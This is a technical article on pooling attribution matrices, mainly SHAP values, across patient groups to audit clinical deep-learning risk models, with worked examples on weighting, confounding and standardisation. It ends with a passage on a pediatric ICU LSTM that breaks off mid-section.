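# Pooling attribution matrices across patient groups to audit clinical deep-learning models

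## What an attribution matrix is and how many are pooled into one

Auditors, who may work for hospitals, regulators or universities, pool attribution matrices to examine what a clinical prediction model relies on. These models are deep-learning systems, or neural networks with many layers of adjustable weights, which take in a patient's hospital record and output a risk, such as the chance of dying in intensive care. Nobody can read the reasons for a prediction from the weights, so researchers compute attributions. An attribution is a number for how much one input contributed to one prediction, under a stated method, and an attribution matrix holds all the attributions for one patient's stay. Pooling combines many matrices into one summary of which inputs matter to the model across a group of patients.

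Ho, Aczon and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting a Recurrent Neural Network’s Predictions of ICU Mortality Risk*, did this for a model at Children's Hospital Los Angeles. Every hour the model takes in 398 features (vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and so on) and returns a new estimate of the child's risk of death. The matrix has a row for each feature and a column for each hour. A much smaller one, for an invented patient, looks like this:

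| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | +0.03 | +0.06 | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Blood lactate | 0.00 | +0.05 | +0.14 | +0.12 |
| Adrenaline dose | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.10 |
| *Predicted risk* | *0.12* | *0.20* | *0.35* | *0.30* |

Lactate tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen, and doctors give adrenaline to support a failing circulation. The base value, the prediction before the model has any of the three inputs, is 0.10. Adding the attributions in a column to the base value gives the predicted risk for that hour, so the risk in hour 3 is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.35. Adrenaline's attribution is slightly negative in the first two hours, when the patient received none, because the absence of the drug is also informative.

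The Los Angeles model is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from hour to hour, so the risk at hour 3 also depends on what happened in hours 1 and 2. One could therefore map the contribution of every feature at every hour to each prediction. Ho and colleagues instead produce a single matrix by explaining each hour's risk from that hour's inputs. Their base value is what the model would have predicted had no new measurement arrived, so in a real matrix it can change from hour to hour. The invented table holds it fixed for simplicity.

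Keeping all the maps raises the problem of how to combine them. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) studied a model that predicts circulatory failure every five minutes over seven days, or 2,016 times per patient. Most of the 14 attribution methods they tried produced a separate map for each prediction, and maps five minutes apart differed greatly even though the patient was in circulatory failure at both times. They found no clear rule for combining the maps, whether by averaging, a rolling window or another method. Their illustrations come from two patients, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

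### SHAP values

The numbers in a matrix are usually SHAP values, which Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, describe as by far the most widely used explanation method in science. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced them. They build on the Shapley value, a rule from the game theory of the 1950s for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the gap between the prediction and the base value. For input *j*,

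$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all *M* inputs, *S* runs over the subsets that leave out *j*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The bracket is the change in the prediction when *j* becomes known. The fraction weights these changes so that the result equals their average over every order in which the inputs could become known.

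Suppose a model predicts 0.10 with no inputs, 0.16 with only heart rate, 0.22 with only lactate, and 0.40 with both. Heart rate adds 0.06 if it comes first and 0.18 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.12. Lactate adds 0.12 if first and 0.24 if second, so its SHAP value is 0.18. The two values sum to 0.30, the difference between the predictions with both inputs and with neither. Each input adds more when the other is already included, and averaging splits that joint effect equally between them.

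Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive division has three properties at once. The attributions sum to the prediction, an absent input receives nothing, and if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that input's attribution does not fall. Exact computation is infeasible for 398 features, because ten inputs already have 1,024 subsets and every further input doubles the number. KernelSHAP, the approximation that Lundberg and Lee proposed, evaluates the model on a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients are the estimated SHAP values. Very small and very large subsets get the most weight. With four inputs, for instance, a subset of one or three counts twice as much as a subset of two.

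### Filling in what the model does not know

Most models cannot run with an input left blank. To compute *v*(*S*), the software has to put something in the place of the unknown inputs, and it takes the substitutes from a background sample: a set of patients, or sometimes a single reference value for each input. There are two ways to draw from it:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

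Here *f* is the model, *x* the patient's values, *X* a patient drawn at random, and the barred *S* the inputs treated as unknown. The marginal version replaces every background patient's known inputs with this patient's values and then averages over all of them. The conditional version averages only over background patients who already share those values. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates the difference with rows of a dataset.

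The choice between marginal and conditional averaging changes the attributions. Suppose a patient has high lactate, the adrenaline dose is treated as unknown, and the model would predict 0.20 without the drug and 0.50 with it. Of 100 background patients, 10 receive adrenaline. Ten of the 100 have lactate as high as this patient's, and 6 of those high-lactate patients receive it. The marginal average uses the rate among all 100 patients, which gives 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.23. The conditional average uses the rate among the high-lactate patients, which gives 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.38. Lactate gets more credit in the conditional average because patients with high lactate are more likely to receive adrenaline.

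An input can earn credit even when the model has no access to it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model of five-year mortality on American health survey data, using age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Conditional SHAP values still gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with inputs the model uses, while marginal values gave it none. Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. In a loan model, resetting the inputs ranked highest by marginal values lowered the predicted risk of default far more than resetting those ranked highest by conditional values. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. An audit of what a model computes is closer to the loan case,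 so marginal values suit it better. Conditional values can still help such an audit by pointing to a sensitive trait that the developers removed but the model partly reconstructs from correlated inputs.

In practice, the choice of average tends to depend on the software. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, point out that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional average but estimated them with the marginal one, and that almost all the common packages compute only marginal values. Computing marginal values requires predictions for combinations of inputs that no patient could have, such as a systolic blood pressure below the mean arterial pressure. The training data contained no such records, so the model's predictions for them have little practical meaning.

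Every SHAP value is also a comparison with the background sample. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to the input's coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the background average. If each additional heartbeat per minute adds 0.002 to the risk, the same model gives the same patient's heart rate of 130 an attribution of 0.06 against a background averaging 100, but only 0.02 against a background of sicker patients averaging 120. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) shows the same effect in a model that adds up its inputs, where replacing a background of zeros with random values between 0 and 10 changes the attributions drastically.

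Changing the background has a less dramatic effect with clinical data. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) raised the share of the rarer outcome in the background from 8.8% to 50%. The ranking of the variables shifted, but those at the top and bottom stayed roughly where they were. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) reports that SHAP values also fluctuate when the background is small, and that the middle of the ranking is less stable than either end. An auditor should therefore put little weight on whether a feature ranks twelfth or twentieth.

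Occlusion methods, which replace an input and record how the output changes, are simpler and also require a choice of substitute. In *Clinical Intervention Prediction and Understanding using Deep Networks*, Suresh, Hunt and colleagues (2017) overwrote one feature at a time with random noise in a recurrent network that predicted when intensive care patients would start or stop treatments such as ventilation. They measured the loss of accuracy, which gives one figure per feature for a whole set of patients rather than a matrix. Versions that compare single predictions can fill a matrix. Since noise may produce values that no patient has, *What went wrong and when?* (2020) introduced a variant that draws the substitute from the feature's own recorded values. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) notes that zero, in data scaled around the mean, represents the average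 over the entire dataset. Ho and colleagues' Learned Binary Masks, also an occlusion method, search for a set of inputs that makes the predicted risk vanish when they are all set to zero.

### Pooling

Write $a^p_{j,t}$ for the attribution of feature *j* at hour *t* for patient *p*, who stays $T_p$ hours, and let the group *G* contain *n* patients. The two usual summaries are

$$\text{signed mean}_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p\in G}\frac{1}{T_p}\sum_{t=1}^{T_p}a^p_{j,t}$$

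$$\text{mean absolute attribution}_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p\in G}\frac{1}{T_p}\sum_{t=1}^{T_p}\bigl|a^p_{j,t}\bigr|$$

For the invented patient alone, heart rate has a signed mean of 0.03 and a mean absolute attribution of 0.04, lactate has 0.078 for both, and adrenaline has 0.035 and 0.045. The signed mean keeps the direction of a feature's effect on the predicted risk, but positive and negative attributions can cancel. The mean absolute attribution measures only the size of the effect. It is the common choice for ranking features, and Ho and colleagues use it.

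The average also depends on which hours are included. Adrenaline's mean absolute attribution is 0.045 over the whole stay but 0.08 over hours 3 and 4, when the risk was high. Including a long stable stretch dilutes the attribution of whatever mattered in a crisis, so summaries of entire stays and summaries of deteriorations describe different aspects of the same model's behaviour. The choice of patients matters too, because it determines the case mix, which is the group's make-up by diagnosis, severity, age and treatment. Differences in case mix can make two groups' averages differ even if the model handles similar patients alike.

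The order of averaging determines how much weight each patient gets. Suppose patient A stays 10 hours, with an attribution of 0.5 for some feature in every hour, and patient B stays 190 hours, with an attribution of 0.1. The formulas above average within each patient first, which gives (0.5 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.30. Averaging all 200 hours together gives (10 × 0.5 + 190 × 0.1) / 200 = 0.12. Both figures are correct, but 0.30 is the average per patient, while 0.12 is the average per hour of care, and patient B supplies 95% of the hours.

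Statisticians know this problem from clustered data. *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* distinguishes inference that weights each cluster equally from inference that weights each member equally. The two can give different results when cluster size is related to the outcome. In intensive care, the patient is the cluster and the hours are its members, and length of stay is clearly related to how ill the patient is. In May 2026, Kahan, Bretz and colleagues (2026) published *CRT-Estimands Framework*, consensus guidance for trials that randomise whole hospitals or schools. They ask investigators to state how they weight individuals and clusters, but leave open which weighting is best. The guidance does not cover attributions, but an audit that reports an average without its weighting omits the same information.

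Some patients return, so the Los Angeles data contain 9,855 encounters, or continuous stays in intensive care, from 7,358 patients. Averaging by encounter counts a child with three stays three times, while averaging by patient counts that child once. *Re-randomisation trials in multi-episode settings* examines the equivalent choice in trials and finds that, for simple differences in means, the two averages agree unless the treatment effect depends on how many episodes a patient has.

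The last choice is normalisation, which rescales the attributions. Ho and colleagues divide their unit-wide averages by the largest one, so that the top feature scores 1. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) converts each prediction's attributions into shares of their total size before any grouping. Applied to the invented patient's averages, this step gives lactate 48%, adrenaline 28% and heart rate 25%. A second patient whose attributions were all ten times smaller would get identical shares, so normalising each patient first gives equal weight to patients whose risk barely moved and those whose risk rose sharply. Normalising after averaging avoids this, but still hides how strongly the model responds to the group as a whole.

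Ibrahim and colleagues also question the use of a single average. They built a dataset in which only feature A was informative for half the records and only feature B for the other half. Their method, which clusters similar attributions, found one group of 953 records with a weight of 0.93 on A and another of 1,047 records with a weight of 0.95 on B. Averaging the two profiles, weighted by group size, would give about 0.47 for A and 0.53 for B, which describes neither group.

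### What an auditor looks for

Pooled attributions are meant to show what kind of information drives a model's predictions. Reliance on physiology is reassuring. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, for example, averages attributions over time and over patients for a model that predicts death in hospital, and finds the largest values for measurements such as bicarbonate, platelet count and systolic blood pressure. Reliance on treatment is more ambiguous, because a drug in the record reflects a doctor's judgement that the patient needed it. Ho and colleagues describe a drug that staff administer only when withdrawing life support. A model could predict death very well from it and still be useless for preventing death. Demographic inputs raise questions of fairness, and some other inputs mostly reflect the ward's habits. Suresh and colleagues found that the time of day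 mattered for predicting when patients would come off vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and suggested that staff may have been leaving patients on them longer than necessary.

A large attribution means that the model's output depends on an input, given the method and the background sample. It does not show that the input causes the outcome or that changing it would help the patient, which would take a trial or a causal analysis to establish. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups*, a July 2026 study that summarises SHAP values within groups of patients who share a chronic condition, warns against reading them causally. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, a study of diabetes and weight-loss drugs from the same month, gives the same warning and adds that highly ranked predictors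 may be markers of severe disease or complicated treatment. The positive attributions for adrenaline in the invented matrix fit that description, so they are no reason to withhold the drug.

An attribution also doesn't show what the model would predict from a different input. In an example from Ho and colleagues, the model predicts 0.45 against a base value of 0.15, and KernelSHAP assigns 0.25 of the difference to a fall in heart rate of 10 beats per minute. An auditor can't work out from the 0.25 what the model would have predicted if the heart rate had fallen by 20 beats or not at all, and has to change the input and run the model again.

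## A worked example: what averages show when patient groups differ

We can most easily see how far differences in case mix can distort pooled averages by using invented numbers, because we then know the model's rule and can check the averages against it.

### Signs that cancel

Suppose heart rate has an attribution of +0.20 for half the patients in a group and −0.20 for the other half. The signed mean is 0 and the mean absolute attribution is 0.20. An auditor who looked only at the signed mean would conclude that the model does not use heart rate, although heart rate contributes to every prediction.

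The same thing happens over the hours of a single stay. Take three patients who each stay 24 hours. Patient A has an attribution of +0.20 in every hour and patient B −0.20 in every hour. Patient C has +0.20 for the first 12 hours and −0.20 for the last 12. The result depends on when the auditor drops the signs:

| When the auditor drops the signs | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| After averaging over all hours and patients | (0.20 − 0.20 + 0) / 3 | 0 |
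| After averaging each stay, before averaging the patients | (0.20 + 0.20 + 0) / 3 | 0.133 |
| At every hour, before any averaging | (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 3 | 0.20 |

Of the three figures, only 0.20 is the mean absolute attribution defined earlier. The figure of 0.133 counts heart rate as unimportant for patient C, although its contribution reversed halfway through the stay. If an audit reports only "average importance", readers cannot tell which of the three was calculated.

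Effects can also cancel within a single attribution, before any averaging. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) uses the model *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2*x*₁*x*₂. If the two inputs are independent and average zero, the SHAP value of *x*₁ is *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂, which is its own effect plus half of the joint effect. When *x*₂ is −1, these parts cancel for every value of *x*₁, yet the prediction still changes with *x*₁. The paper suggests adding the absolute values of the parts instead. For *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = −1, that gives 2 instead of 0. Taking the absolute value of each hour's attribution would not help here, since each is already 0.

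### The linear case

Linear models show exactly what the two averages measure. Let the model be *f*(*x*) = *b* + Σ *w*ₖ*x*ₖ, and write a bar over an input for its average in the background sample. With marginal SHAP values, the expected output when only the inputs in *S* are known is

$$v(S)=b+\sum_{k\in S}w_k x_k+\sum_{k\notin S}w_k\bar{x}_k$$

When input *j* becomes known, a single term changes, from the weight times the background average to the weight times the patient's own value. The change is the same whichever other inputs are already known, so averaging over every order leaves it as it is:

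$$\phi_j=w_j\,(x_j-\bar{x}_j)$$

Lundberg and Lee give this result for independent inputs, and Chen and colleagues point out that marginal values keep the same form when the inputs are correlated. Conditional values change form in that case because they split the credit among correlated inputs.

Now average the attribution over the whole background population. The patients' mean value equals the background mean, so the signed mean is zero however large the weight is. Within a group *G* it becomes

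$$\text{signed mean}_{j,G}=w_j\,(\bar{x}_{j,G}-\bar{x}_j)$$

which is the weight times the distance between the group's average input and the background's. The mean absolute attribution is the size of the weight times the average distance of the individual patients from the background mean. It therefore mixes how strongly the model responds to an input with how much that input varies, and an input that is unusual in only a few patients gets a small average even if its effect on them is large. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) finds the same dependence, with importance in a linear model proportional to the weight times the input's standard deviation.

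*CIMLA* (2023), a method for comparing causal networks, replaces the mean absolute attribution with the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared attribution. In a linear model whose inputs have been rescaled to a variance of 1, this equals the absolute value of the input's weight. That holds for the population used for the rescaling, but groups within it can still have different averages and spreads, so their root mean squares can differ even though the model's weights are the same.

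The signed mean is also zero for nonlinear models. With conditional SHAP values, averaging *v*(*S*) over the population gives the overall average prediction for every subset *S*, so each change in the Shapley formula averages to zero. Marginal SHAP values also average to zero, even when the inputs are dependent. Merrick and Taly (2019) show in *The Explanation Game* that a marginal SHAP value is an average of comparisons with individual background patients, and swapping the two patients in a comparison reverses its sign. In the earlier example with two inputs, let the prediction be 0.10 for one reference patient and 0.40 for the patient of interest. Heart rate gets +0.12. In the reverse comparison, replacing heart rate first lowers the prediction from 0.40 to 0.22, and replacing it second lowers it from 0.16 to 0.10, so the average is −0.12. If the background patients are the same patients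 whose predictions the auditor explains, every pair occurs in both directions and the total is zero. With KernelSHAP estimates, the mean will differ slightly from zero.

This rule does not generally hold for a single fixed baseline *r*. In a linear model, the attribution is then *w*(*x* − *r*), and its mean over the population is zero only when *r* equals the population average. The mean attribution in the Los Angeles model is also not guaranteed to be zero, because the model's base value changes from hour to hour.

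The signed mean is still useful for explaining why the model rates a group as riskier than average, though it doesn't measure how much the model relies on each input. SHAP values add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, so a group's signed means show how much each input contributes to the difference between the group's mean predicted risk and the population's.

Neither average reliably shows whether higher values of an input raise or lower the risk. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove this in *φ-Table* with a model that depends on the square of one input. Body temperature could behave this way if the model rated fever and hypothermia as equally dangerous. Its mean absolute attribution would be large, but a straight line fitted to the predictions would have a slope of zero. Kim and colleagues propose reporting such slopes and a measure of how well the straight-line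 summary fits the model's predictions beside the SHAP ranking.

### One rule, two averages

Suppose a linear model scores patients' risk of death on a scale wider than the 0-to-1 range of a probability. One input equals 1 for patients receiving antibiotics and 0 for the rest, and its weight is 1 for everyone. Patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, make up 10% of the unit. Doctors give antibiotics to 92% of them and to 12% of the other patients, so 20% of the unit receives antibiotics.

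Each treated patient has an attribution of 1 − 0.20 = 0.80, and each untreated patient has 0 − 0.20 = −0.20. For the sepsis patients, the signed mean is 0.92 × 0.80 − 0.08 × 0.20 = 0.72 and the mean absolute attribution is 0.736 + 0.016 = 0.752. For the other patients, the signed mean is 0.12 × 0.80 − 0.88 × 0.20 = −0.08 and the mean absolute attribution is 0.096 + 0.176 = 0.272.

The mean absolute attribution is nearly three times as large in sepsis, although the model adds exactly 1 to the score of any treated patient. The whole difference comes from prescribing, so it doesn't show that the model relies more on antibiotics when the patient has sepsis. Epidemiologists call it confounding when a difference in case mix is mistaken for a difference in the thing under study. Antibiotics also appear in the Los Angeles model's attributions for sepsis, so the example is plausible.

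The choice of background can change the picture again, or even reverse it:

| Background | Signed mean, sepsis | Signed mean, others | Mean absolute, sepsis | Mean absolute, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole unit | 0.72 | −0.08 | 0.752 | 0.272 |
| Each group's own patients | 0 | 0 | 0.147 | 0.211 |
| A fixed baseline of no antibiotics | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.12 |

Antibiotics look less important in sepsis than elsewhere when each group serves as its own background. Nearly every sepsis patient receives them, so receiving them hardly distinguishes one sepsis patient from another. Merrick and Taly found the same effect in a toy hiring model that accepts applicants only if they are male and good at lifting. For an applicant who is both, KernelSHAP gives 0.45 to lifting and only 0.05 to being male, because 90% of the applicants are male and 50% are good lifters. An auditor looking for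 sex discrimination would badly underestimate it from these figures, since the model requires both traits equally.

A group's attributions can change when only other patients change. If doctors began giving antibiotics to 32% of the patients without sepsis, the rate in the whole unit would rise to 38% and the signed mean in sepsis would fall from 0.72 to 0.54, even though the model and the sepsis patients stayed the same. *VARSHAP* (2025) objects to SHAP on related grounds, arguing that an explanation of a model's local behaviour should not depend on the distribution of the whole dataset. This dependence does little harm in an audit as long as every group has the same background and the audit report names it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that suppliers of explanations take responsibility for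 such matters by attaching a card that states what a reader can and cannot conclude.

Common software makes the unadjusted comparison easy. The SHAP library's documentation includes a bar plot that splits patients into women and men and shows the mean absolute SHAP value of every feature for each sex, without adjusting for differences in age or illness. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, advise against using SHAP even to compare individual patients across subgroups, because attributions "are not calibrated across different patient populations". The averages do mislead, but ruling out individual comparisons seems too strict for a single model with a common background, where an attribution of 0.80 has the same meaning in both groups.

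In the antibiotic example, the auditor can recover the rule by comparing treated with untreated patients within each group. The difference in attribution is 0.80 − (−0.20) = 1 in both groups, and it stays 1 under all three backgrounds in the table. Plotting attributions against input values separately for each group is therefore more informative than comparing two averages. In a neural network, the plot will be more scattered because the attribution for a given value also depends on the patient's other inputs.

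### Standardisation

When the attribution of an input depends on how ill the patient is, groups with different severity will have different averages. Standardisation reweights the groups to a common case mix before comparing them. Let *m* be the mean absolute attribution among patients of group *G* with severity *s*, *p* the share of the group with that severity, and *q* the share in the common mix:

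$$\text{crude mean}_G=\sum_s p_{G,s}\,m_{G,s}\qquad\text{standardised mean}_G=\sum_s q_s\,m_{G,s}$$

Suppose lactate has a mean absolute attribution of 0.30 in severe cases and 0.05 in mild ones, whether or not the patient has sepsis. Severe cases make up 60% of sepsis patients and 10% of other patients. Sepsis patients are a tenth of the unit, so 15% of all its patients are severe cases. This example uses that split, 15% severe and 85% mild, as the common mix.

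| | Sepsis | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution in severe cases | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mean absolute attribution in mild cases | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Share of severe cases | 60% | 10% |
| Crude mean | 0.20 | 0.075 |
| Mean standardised to 15% severe | 0.0875 | 0.0875 |

The standardised figure is 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.85 × 0.05 for both groups, so the apparent difference disappears. In practice, the auditor weights each severe sepsis case by 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25 and each mild one by 0.85 / 0.40 = 2.125. All attributions should be computed against the same background before this step, because reweighting changes how much each patient contributes to the average but doesn't change the reference point of each attribution.

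A real difference remains after standardisation, though its size depends on the common mix. If lactate had a mean absolute attribution of 0.40 in severe sepsis and the other figures stayed the same, the standardised means would be 0.1025 and 0.0875 with 15% severe cases, a gap of 0.015. With 60% severe cases they would be 0.26 and 0.20, a gap of 0.06. Publishing the figures for severe and mild cases separately avoids having to choose a mix.

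*ShapShift* (2026) applies a related idea to predictions. It divides patients into subgroups with a decision tree and attributes a shift in the average prediction between two populations to changes in subgroup proportions. An auditor could use it to find which differences in case mix account for a gap in predicted risk, before checking whether the attributions also differ.

Standardisation needs the groups to overlap in severity. If the sepsis group had no mild cases, the auditor would have no attributions for them to reweight, and any figure for mild sepsis would be a guess. Having very few mild cases is almost as bad, because if there were only two, each would supply 42.5% of the standardised mean. The auditor can restrict the comparison to the range of severity that both groups cover, but this leaves out the most typical sepsis patients.

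Adjustment can also remove what the audit is looking for. If both groups in the antibiotic example had the unit's treatment rate of 20%, both would have a mean absolute attribution of 0.32, and the averages would no longer show that the model's scores for sepsis patients depend heavily on a doctor's decision to treat. A hospital that wants to know what drives the predictions on its own ward needs the crude average, because it reflects the patients the model will assess. Standardised averages are useful for judging whether the model treats comparable patients alike. But severity scores often include treatments or depend on which tests the staff ordered, and adjusting for such a score may hide unequal care.

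### Resampling patients

An average from a few dozen patients could easily have been different with other patients. The bootstrap is the usual way to estimate how different. It draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the average. After perhaps 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

With attribution matrices, the auditor should sample whole patients and keep each patient's hours together. Hours from the same stay resemble each other, so sampling them separately greatly overstates the amount of independent data. Suppose 50 patients stay 100 hours each. The patients' own averages for some feature have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the hourly values vary independently around each patient's average with a standard deviation of 0.05. Treating the 5,000 hours as independent gives a margin of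 about ±0.003, while treating the 50 patients as independent gives about ±0.028, nine times as wide. A difference of 0.01 between two such groups would look conclusive under the first calculation but fall well within the margin of error under the second.

When the auditor draws a patient, the sample should include all of that patient's encounters. If the groups overlap, the auditor should draw from the whole unit and recalculate every group's average from the same draw, so that a patient with both sepsis and cancer counts in both groups. For standardised means, the auditor should also recalculate the weights in each draw, because the shares of severe and mild cases change.

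Statisticians have only recently worked out formal methods for measuring the uncertainty in such averages. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, observe that mean absolute SHAP values are widely used but that there was no procedure for computing their confidence intervals, and they supply one. Their problem is partly different from an auditor's, because they want the SHAP values of the true relationship between inputs and outcome, which they have to estimate, whereas an auditor can run the finished model. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) covers conditional values, which require estimating conditional averages even when the model is fixed. Both methods assume independent observations. The hours of one stay are not independent, so an auditor cannot treat each hour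 as a separate patient.

Resampling patients doesn't account for other sources of error. Merrick and Taly calculate confidence intervals for one of these, the error from using a limited number of background patients. KernelSHAP also adds noise, and taking absolute values turns that noise into apparent importance. If a feature has no effect but its estimated attributions scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, its mean absolute attribution will be about 0.016. Every bootstrap sample has the same inflation, so the bootstrap interval doesn't reflect it. Rerunning KernelSHAP with more subsets can reveal the problem, because the average for an unused feature then shrinks.

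### A separate model for each comorbidity

All the examples so far involve one model and several groups. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* instead compares eight kinds of model in each of 27 groups. It uses MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records from Boston, and groups patients by chronic condition, such as dementia, diabetes or heart failure. Each model had to distinguish patients with a sepsis diagnosis from those without one. The researchers then calculated SHAP values for ten selected combinations of group and model. Red cell distribution width (a measure of how much red blood cells vary in size), age and magnesium were often among the prominent features.

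The SHAP values in the ten plots do not support comparing the signs of sepsis between groups, such as dementia and alcohol abuse, because each plot explains a different model trained on different patients. Matching the reported scores to the full results shows that the selected models also used three different algorithms: CatBoost for three groups, XGBoost for four and LightGBM for three. All three build their predictions from many decision trees, but they grow the trees differently and can divide the credit between correlated blood tests differently. If magnesium ranks higher in one group, the cause may be the patients, the training data or the algorithm.

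The study also doesn't mention a common background. It describes SHAP values as shifts from "the model baseline", and each model has its own baseline. If each explanation used its own group as background, a measurement that is abnormal in nearly everyone in that group would lose importance, as antibiotics did when sepsis patients were compared only with each other. Red cell distribution width may be such a measurement in the group with deficiency anaemias, which tend to raise it.

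The study also doesn't specify a common output scale. Tree-based models often calculate in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, before converting to a probability. An increase of 1 in log-odds raises a 10% risk to about 23%, but a 50% risk to about 73%. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* reports from simulations that even the relative importance of two features can change between log-odds, probabilities and yes-or-no decisions. Ranking features within a single model is safer than comparing the sizes of attributions between models, but rankings also depend on how much each measurement varies in the group.

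The groups also overlap, since one patient can have both depression and diabetes, and the researchers warn against treating differences in performance as independent comparisons. They did not keep the individual predictions, so they could not calculate confidence intervals for the models' accuracy. It is also unclear how they chose the ten groups. The paper describes them as those with the highest F1-macro, a score that gives equal weight to recognising patients with and without sepsis. But the group with chronic blood loss is not included, even though its reported score of 0.872 is higher than those of nine of the ten.

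A more basic problem is that the models may have learned from measurements taken after the sepsis began, because the one surviving script for assembling the data applies no cut-off before the sepsis admission. A high attribution for a clotting test could then reflect the illness itself rather than an early sign of it. The researchers acknowledge this and present their results as retrospective classification, not early warning. The plots describe ten separate models and are useful for suggesting hypotheses. Red cell distribution width recurs across groups, which is a reasonable hint that it carries information about sepsis in these data, but the groups overlap, so this is weaker evidence than ten independent findings would be.

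For a proper comparison, an auditor would train one model on patients from all the groups, using only measurements taken before the onset of sepsis, and explain it with one background and one output scale. The auditor could then standardise for age and severity and resample by patient. Even part of this is impossible with the existing models, because all ten are tree-based and the published materials don't include their training scripts. Researchers with access to MIMIC-IV would have to start again from the original records.

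## The Los Angeles children's ICU model, explained by diagnosis and across the unit

Ho and colleagues used a single model, which the sepsis study of 27 comorbidity groups lacked. They trained it on children with every kind of diagnosis, explained its predictions for each child, and only then grouped the attribution matrices by diagnosis. The work first appeared in 2019, and the final version came out in the *Journal of Biomedical Informatics* in 2021, so the results describe a recurrent network of that period.

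### The model and its inputs

The group split its 9,855 encounters into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The test set has 2,008 encounters, of which 83 (about 4%) ended in death. Respiratory illness is the largest diagnostic category, with 28% of the test encounters.

The model is a three-layer long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that learns what to keep in memory and what to discard. Ho and colleagues measured its accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen child who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Twelve hours after admission, the network's AUC was 0.93. Two established clinical scores, PIM2 and PRISM3-12, had AUCs of 0.86 and 0.88. The network's AUC approached 1 by the end of the stay, when death or discharge was close and therefore easier to predict.

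None of the 398 inputs states the diagnosis. About 210 of them are drugs, and most of the others are vital signs, bedside observations, laboratory results and interventions such as ventilator settings. The network receives the changes in these features instead of their values. In the first hour each input is the difference between the child's value and the population mean, and in every later hour it is the change since the hour before. If the mean heart rate is 100, the recoding works like this (leaving aside any rescaling):

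| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded heart rate | 130 | none | 120 | 120 |
| Input to the network | +30 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

The network cannot distinguish the zero in hour 2, when nobody recorded a heart rate, from the zero in hour 4, when the heart rate stayed the same. Ho and colleagues justify treating the two alike by arguing that staff who take no new measurement consider the patient stable. That is reasonable for vital signs, but less so for a blood test that nobody ordered or a result that came back late.

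The recoding matters even more for drugs. An infusion that runs at a constant dose for two days produces a non-zero input when it starts, then zeros until someone changes the dose. The network has to retain the information that the drug is running, and an attribution method that uses only the current hour's inputs will assign no credit to the drug during the hours of zeros.

### How the Learned Binary Mask works

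Write *x* for a child's whole input matrix and *f* for the network, which turns it into a sequence of hourly risks. A Learned Binary Mask *M* has the same shape as *x* and contains only zeros and ones. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry should make the predicted risk vanish in every hour:

$$f(M\odot x)=0$$

Setting every entry of *M* to zero might achieve this, but it would explain nothing, so the method looks for a mask with as few zeros as possible. The attribution matrix is 1 − *M*, in which a 1 marks an input that the mask removed.

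Ho and colleagues want a binary mask because half of an input often has no meaning. A child either had a chest X-ray or did not, and the Glasgow Coma Score, which rates consciousness from 3 to 15, takes only whole numbers. But neural networks learn through small adjustments, which are impossible if every entry in the mask must be exactly 0 or 1, so the method has two steps.

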